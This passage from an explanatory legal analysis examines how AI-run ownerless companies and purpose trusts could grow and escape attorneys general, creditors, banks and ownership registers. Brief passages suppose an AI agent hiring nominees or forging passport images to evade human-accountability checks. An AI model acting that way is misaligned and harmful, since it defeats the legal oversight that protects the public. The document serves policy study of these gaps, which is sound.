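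| Company taxed at 21 percent, plus the accumulated earnings tax every year | 4.42% | $366 million | Nothing | $155 million |
| Company taxed at 21 percent | 5.53% | $503 million | Nothing | $107 million |

The two foundations differ because the law subtracts the investment tax from the required payout, so a foundation that pays only the minimum gives up exactly 5 percent of its assets a year in payout and tax combined. The fourth row is a worst case that ignores the amount a company may accumulate without penalty. Even then, the company more than triples, so the penalty tax would slow an ownerless company's growth but not stop it.

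The largest omission is the tax treatment of the initial contribution. A gift to a foundation is free of gift tax and usually earns the donor an income tax deduction. A gift to a purpose trust earns no deduction and would generally incur a 40 percent gift tax above a lifetime exemption of $15 million. The same probably applies to a founder who puts money into an LLC and then gives up the membership, although nobody receives the gift in the usual sense. A founder with $100 million and an unused exemption would owe about $24 million in gift tax and could contribute the other $76 million. After 30 years the trust would hold about $256 million and the company about $381 million, both still well above the foundation's total.

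Some of the other factors the table omits favour the ownerless vehicles. Investors owe no tax on most gains until they sell, so a fund that bought shares and held them would grow faster than the table shows. If all of the trust's income were long-term gains or qualified dividends, its top rate would be 23.8 percent, and it would reach about $475 million even if it paid that tax every year. A business can also deduct the full cost of much of its equipment, including servers, in the year it buys them, so a company whose program spent the profits on more computing power might pay very little tax as it grew. The table also leaves out estate tax, which can take 40 percent of a large fortune when its human owner dies but would not apply to a vehicle without an owner.

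State taxes, management fees and bad years would reduce these totals, most of all for a company with a badly run business. The 7 percent return is a reasonable guess for a portfolio of shares and bonds, but it would be optimistic for a loss-making shop like Andon Market. An ownerless fund would probably grow most reliably if its program did little except hold investments. Inflation would reduce all the totals too. At 3 percent a year, the $181 million held by the foundation that pays out only the minimum would buy what about $75 million buys today, a quarter less than it started with, while the company's $503 million would still buy about twice what it started with.

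## Who could bring such a vehicle to court or shut it down

Even if no tax or payout rule stops an ownerless fund from growing, it could still lose its money in a lawsuit. Whoever sued would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and enough information to use it. For a charity, a public official usually has both. The people who know most about an ownerless company, such as its programmer or hosting firm, mostly have no right to challenge its management, and the officials who could may not know the company exists.

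### Why the attorney general's power stops at charity

The public that benefits from a charity is too large and vague to sue for itself, so the state attorney general usually sues on its behalf. Section 110 of the Uniform Trust Code gives the attorney general "the rights of a qualified beneficiary with respect to a charitable trust". An attorney general can therefore demand accounts from the trustees and ask a court to remove them or make them repay money they misspent. If the charity's purpose becomes impossible or wasteful, a court can redirect the property to a similar charitable purpose.

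These powers can work even against well-connected trustees. Hawaii's attorney general went to court over the management of the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust worth billions of dollars, and the IRS threatened to revoke its tax exemption. By the end of 1999 all five trustees were out of office. Information was easier to get than it would be with an LLC, because most tax-exempt charities must file annual returns that anyone can read.

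The same section of the code gives equivalent rights over a noncharitable purpose trust to its enforcer, and does not mention the attorney general. This division was deliberate, and it leaves a rich purpose trust with no public official responsible for it. Bermuda is an exception, because its Attorney General can act as a last resort. Oregon's stewardship trust is only a partial exception, since it relies mainly on extra private supervisors.

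An attorney general's charity powers are even less likely to apply to a zero-member LLC, unless it holds charitable property. If the founders of a memberless digital library had raised donations from the public, an attorney general could plausibly treat the donations as charitable property and sue over their misuse. An attorney general would lack that basis for suing a company that sells cloud storage and keeps the profits, because the company hasn't promised to use its money for charity.

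### No member to sue

In an ordinary LLC, a member can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, when the people running the company refuse to sue, perhaps because they took its money themselves. Under the Delaware Code, the plaintiff must be a member or an assignee, someone who has acquired a member's interest without becoming a member. A zero-member LLC has neither if the founder also cancelled their right to distributions.

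In Delaware, creditors of an LLC cannot take a missing member's place by suing the managers on the company's behalf. CML V lent money in April 2007 to JetDirect, a private jet company whose board already knew of serious deficiencies in its accounting systems, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *CML V, LLC v. Bax*. CML later sued the managers on JetDirect's behalf. In 2011 Delaware's Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent LLC cannot bring such a suit, although creditors of an insolvent corporation can. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Affirms Creditors Have No Right to Derivative Suit* (2011) quotes the court's description of the statutory rule as "clear, unequivocal and exclusive".

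An outsider also cannot ask for the company to be dissolved on the ground that it can no longer follow its operating agreement, because the Delaware Code lets only members and managers apply on that ground.

A founder could fill these gaps voluntarily. A Delaware operating agreement can give rights to people who are not parties to it, so the founder could use it to give someone the power to inspect the records and go to court, much like the enforcer of a purpose trust. But the law does not require this, and a founder who wanted the program left alone would have little reason to do it.

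Outsiders might have more success against a programmer who updates the software. Under the Delaware Code, anyone who "participates materially in the management" of an LLC counts as a manager for the purpose of serving a lawsuit. A programmer who regularly changed how the company made decisions might qualify, and a plaintiff could then serve him or her through the company's registered agent. The plaintiff would still need a claim against the programmer.

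### What creditors and injured people can reach

The company's creditors do not need a member's permission to sue it. CML also sued JetDirect directly in the Delaware Court of Chancery for breaching the loan agreement. Someone injured by a memberless company's equipment could likewise sue the company for compensation.

The company cannot avoid a lawsuit by making itself hard to find. If a plaintiff's reasonable efforts to deliver the lawsuit fail, the Delaware Code allows delivery to the Secretary of State instead, who mails a letter to the company's last known address. The lawsuit then proceeds, and if the program running the company missed the letter, the company would probably lose by default.

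A successful plaintiff can collect from the company's bank accounts, its servers and the money its customers owe it. If the company owns the copyright in the program that manages it, a court might order the sale of that copyright, and the buyer could then stop the company from using the program. State laws on fraudulent transfers also let creditors recover property that a debtor moved to another company to keep it from them.

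If the company stops paying its debts, creditors can force it into bankruptcy. This normally takes three creditors with undisputed claims totaling a little over $20,000, but one is enough if the company has fewer than twelve. A bankruptcy trustee would then control the company's property, including its right to sue people who harmed it. Bankruptcy therefore fills much of the gap left by the JetDirect case, but only for a company in financial trouble.

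Creditors have two weaknesses as a check on ownerless wealth. Like the storage broker's landlord, they may be unable to collect anything the company holds in Bitcoin. More importantly, they can demand only what the company owes them. If the company in the earlier comparison, with $503 million after thirty years, lost a $60,000 lawsuit over a leak, it would still have more than $502.9 million after paying. Once paid, the plaintiff would have no reason to care what happened to the rest of the money.

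A purpose trust's creditors would generally sue the trustee and collect from the trust's property. If the trust owns an LLC, the LLC's creditors can ordinarily collect only from the LLC's assets.

### Dissolved but still running

Delaware law dissolves a company that has lost its last member, unless somebody becomes a member in time. But dissolution doesn't by itself stop the business. The Delaware Code leaves winding it up to a manager or, if there is none, to the members or a person they approve. The Court of Chancery can take over the winding up if a member, a manager, an assignee or a member's personal representative asks it to.

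An executor could make that request if the founder had died as the last member. If the founder had instead resigned and given up every claim to the company's money, there might be no one on the list left to make it. The code also lets a creditor, or anyone else who shows "good cause", ask the court to appoint a receiver to take charge of the company's property. But that section applies only after someone has filed a certificate cancelling the company, and a program instructed to keep the business going would not file one.

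A memberless Delaware LLC could therefore be legally dissolved but keep signing contracts, because dissolution would not automatically close it. A customer or supplier who discovered the dissolution might dispute those contracts.

The state can cancel a company for administrative failures even if no member asks it to. In Delaware these include leaving the annual tax unpaid for three years and failing to replace a registered agent who has resigned. Under the uniform LLC act, a state can also dissolve a company for failing to file its reports. These powers apply to neglected companies, so a program that met these requirements could avoid them for as long as it had money, however large its fortune became.

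### The corporate death penalty

Delaware's attorney general has a more useful power, which doesn't require the vehicle to have a charitable purpose. Under a 2018 provision of the Delaware Code, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. The court can then appoint receivers and make whatever orders are "just and equitable" about the company's assets.

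The attorney general used this power against companies connected with Backpage.com, a classified advertising site. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, says the site repeatedly ran advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. It adds that courts reserve cancellation, which lawyers sometimes call the "corporate death penalty", for severe and continual crimes. Pileggi (2019), in *Delaware A.G. Obtains Cancellation of LLC Certificate of Formation*, reports that the case ended in June 2019 with a consent judgment. Because the companies agreed to the result, the case gives little guidance on less extreme conduct.

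In Delaware, the attorney general could reasonably argue that a company abuses its existence by operating without an owner, because the law dissolves a company with no members and this one would have kept trading for years afterwards. That argument would not work against a trust-owned LLC, which has a member. Saving money is lawful, so the attorney general would probably need to show real wrongdoing to succeed against that LLC.

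Bayern's reading of the law is strongest in states that follow the uniform LLC act, which has no equivalent of Delaware's provision. Some of those states have added one or have older procedures for challenging the misuse of a charter, but a founder could look for a state whose attorney general has the weakest powers.

The attorney general's power to shut down the company also doesn't extend to an ordinary purpose trust that owns it. The Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of trust; proceedings* allows a similar action against a statutory trust, but an ordinary purpose trust has no such certificate to cancel. If the attorney general shut down a trust-owned LLC that had broken the law, any assets left after its debts were paid would go to the trustee, who could form another company.

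### Crime and forfeiture

Prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, and courts can fine it, but if a program made every decision, prosecutors might have no human intent to prove. Offences that do not require intent, including many environmental and food-safety violations, would be easier to prove.

Civil forfeiture partly avoids the question of intent because the government sues the property itself. It can take the proceeds of many crimes, or money involved in laundering, without convicting anybody. This makes forfeiture work well against an ownerless fund, though the company could hire a lawyer to contest the case. The government would still have to connect the property to a crime and get control of it. A bank can hand over an account, but the government may be unable to seize Bitcoin that only the program can spend.

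Forfeiture and fines therefore threaten a criminal company, which weakens LoPucki's prediction that AI-controlled companies would do best in crime. They do not affect a company that earns its money lawfully and never spends it.

### Where the money goes when nobody is left

A company that winds up must first pay its creditors. In Delaware it must also set money aside for claims that are likely to emerge within ten years of its dissolution. Under the Delaware Code, the remainder then goes to the members, but the Code has no rule for a company without members.

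A founder can use the operating agreement to choose in advance who receives the surplus. The agreement could name a charity, or a second LLC that runs a copy of the same program. If it names the second LLC, an ordinary dissolution would move the surplus from one ownerless company to another. After a cancellation for abuse, the Court of Chancery has a better basis for refusing such a transfer, because it can make equitable orders.

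If the agreement names nobody, several people have plausible claims. Under the uniform act, the surplus goes to anyone who still holds a right to distributions, even a former member. The founder or the founder's heirs could argue that they never fully gave up that right. A founder who left a Delaware company without waiving the fair value of their interest would also have a claim.

Failing all of these, the state would probably have the best claim. In English law, property that a company still owns when it is dissolved generally passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* (ownerless goods) under the Companies Act 2006. American states have a similar principle, escheat, but their statutes mostly deal with people who die without heirs and owners who have lost touch with their property. No American court appears to have decided who receives the surplus of an LLC that deliberately had no members.

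Who would receive the surplus after a dissolution affects who has a reason to seek one. If it went to the state, an attorney general would have a financial reason to look for rich companies without members. If the founder's heirs could claim it, they would have the same motive to sue that Thellusson's family had. A well-drafted agreement that sent the money to another ownerless vehicle would remove both incentives.

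### Ownership registers

An attorney general who wanted to find such companies would get little help from federal records. The 2021 Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to create a central database of the people who own or control American companies. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of the database, assumed that every company had at least one person who substantially controlled it. A company run by a program would have had to either name someone or explain why it couldn't.

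In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. The exemption is now permanent, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's press release *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (August 11, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* gives August 14 as the date the rule took effect. FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about Americans. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

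Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that this may not be the end of the act for domestic companies. Congress has not repealed it, so a later administration could try to require the reports again. It would have to collect the deleted information again, and by then some founders might have left their companies.

The European Union does nearly the opposite. If a company there cannot identify a beneficial owner after trying every possible means, it must name its senior managers instead. From July 2027, a new EU regulation will also require such a company to declare to the national register that it has found no owner. These declarations would give officials a list of companies worth examining, although many would have innocent explanations, such as widely scattered shareholders. Naming managers works only if the company has a human one. German company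 law guarantees this, but an American LLC run by a program might have no manager to name.

### The name on the bank's form

American banks still have to ask who owns and who controls a company, and the regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR, has a separate test for each. Under the ownership test, a bank must identify "each individual, if any" who owns at least 25 percent of the company, so it may identify no one. The control test omits "if any" and requires the bank to identify "a single individual" with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company.

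A company with no owners must still name a person to its bank. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, updated in May 2026, explain that this person should be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization operates and has access to information about its daily business. A memberless LLC directed entirely by a program has nobody who fits that description. It could hire a chief executive, but the program would no longer be running the company if the chief executive really ran it.

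The form would be easier for a trust-owned LLC to complete. When a trust owns 25 percent or more of a company, FinCEN treats the trustee as the owner, even if the trustee is itself a company. The bank must still identify a human who controls the LLC. An officer of a corporate trustee might truthfully be named as that person if the operating agreement gave the officer real authority.

These checks are much stronger when a company opens its first account than afterwards. A founder can truthfully name himself or herself as its manager and leave a month later. Until February 2026, banks had to identify a company's owners and managers again whenever it opened another account. FinCEN now lets them skip this unless they learn facts that cast doubt on the old information or their own risk assessment calls for a new check. A routine review of the account does not by itself require them to check again.

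FinCEN proposed on November 17 to make that relief permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. The relief spares banks much pointless paperwork, but it also removes one of the few occasions on which a bank might have discovered that a founder was gone.

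The rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and securities and futures brokers. It does not apply to a program that holds Bitcoin under its own private key, because no institution opens an account for it. Such a program would face the check only when it needed a bank, for instance to pay a landlord in dollars.

### Registered agents

The rules on registered agents also connect a named person to the company. Every Delaware LLC must give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a "natural person" who can receive messages. Under the Delaware Code, agents must follow state regulations on checking these contacts' identities. An agent that serves more than 50 entities must have a human officer, director or manager present at its Delaware office.

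The contact can be an employee or a designated agent, so the contact need not own, manage or know much about the company. The public certificate does not include the contact's details. If a company fails to provide a contact, its registered agent "may resign", but the statute does not require the agent to resign. A resignation would eventually lead to the company's cancellation.

These rules have an odd gap, because an LLC may act as its own registered agent and would then be responsible for checking the identity of its own contact. It would still need a real office in Delaware, open often enough to accept lawsuits, since the code forbids an agent to work only over the internet.

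### Paid nominees

The cheapest way to satisfy a bank or an agent is to pay somebody to use their name. FinCEN does not allow a company to name "nominees" or "straw men", but it makes the company responsible for telling the truth. The bank may rely on what the company's representative says unless it has reason to doubt it, and does not have to investigate the ownership structure itself. It can accept a photocopy of the named person's driving licence.

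Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, discusses this problem in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He suggests that an AI agent could hire a nominee remotely, forge a passport image, or buy a company someone else had formed. "Humanless companies may already exist", he writes, but nobody may be checking. This is speculation, but it is hard to disprove because so few countries have public ownership registers.

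Knobel would require every company to have at least one human, preferably a local resident who proves their identity in person. A licensed professional could confirm that the human exists. The check would apply again whenever the company changed hands. He thinks it would also help against companies that own each other in a circle. Most importantly, the human would be liable if nobody else was.

Liability would make this proposal more than another form to file. People would charge far more to answer for a company's conduct than to lend it their name, and a careful person would insist on the power to stop the program. But a desperate or dishonest nominee might accept the risk, and a nominee with no money could not compensate anyone. The proposal also wouldn't catch the founder in Bayern's scheme, who is a real person when the company is formed, unless the law treated the founder's departure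 as a change of ownership.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) suggests capping a company's identity rating at that of the accountable people behind it. The rating would also depend on whether those people had valid authority to act for the company. A bank could then refuse large transfers from a company whose only human was a poorly verified nominee. The system would be less effective against a nominee with excellent documents but no real influence.

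The arrangement is risky for the program too. A bank may take instructions from the official named on its forms, and a nominee in that role could empty the account without having to answer to an owner. The company could sue, but only if the program detected the loss and still had enough money to hire a lawyer.

### The enforcers compared

The table assumes that the vehicles are American, and that the founder has left and kept no claim to the money.

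| Vehicle | Attorney general | Someone inside the structure | Creditors and injured people | Registries and banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Can sue over its management and ask a court to redirect its assets | Directors or trustees | Can collect what it owes them | Most file public tax returns |
| Zero-member LLC | Can seek cancellation for abuse in Delaware; less certain elsewhere | Nobody, unless the agreement appoints a watchdog | Can collect from the company, but cannot demand the surplus | Cancellation for unpaid tax or lack of an agent; a human name for the first bank account |
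| Two LLCs that own each other | As for a zero-member LLC, but each has a member | Each company could sue on the other's behalf, but the program directs both | Can collect from whichever company owes them | As for a zero-member LLC, for each company |
| Noncharitable purpose trust | Usually no role | The enforcer | Can generally collect from the trust's property through the trustee | No certificate to cancel; a bank deals with the trustee |
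| LLC owned by a purpose trust | Can seek the LLC's cancellation for abuse in Delaware, but not the trust's | The trustee, as member, with the enforcer watching | Can ordinarily collect only from the LLC | As for a zero-member LLC; a bank also records the trustee as owner |
| Delaware AIC, under the draft law | Can ask a court to dissolve it | Its member, which a program may direct | Can collect from the AIC and enforce the member's duty to add capital | The Secretary of State can order its dissolution during the trial |
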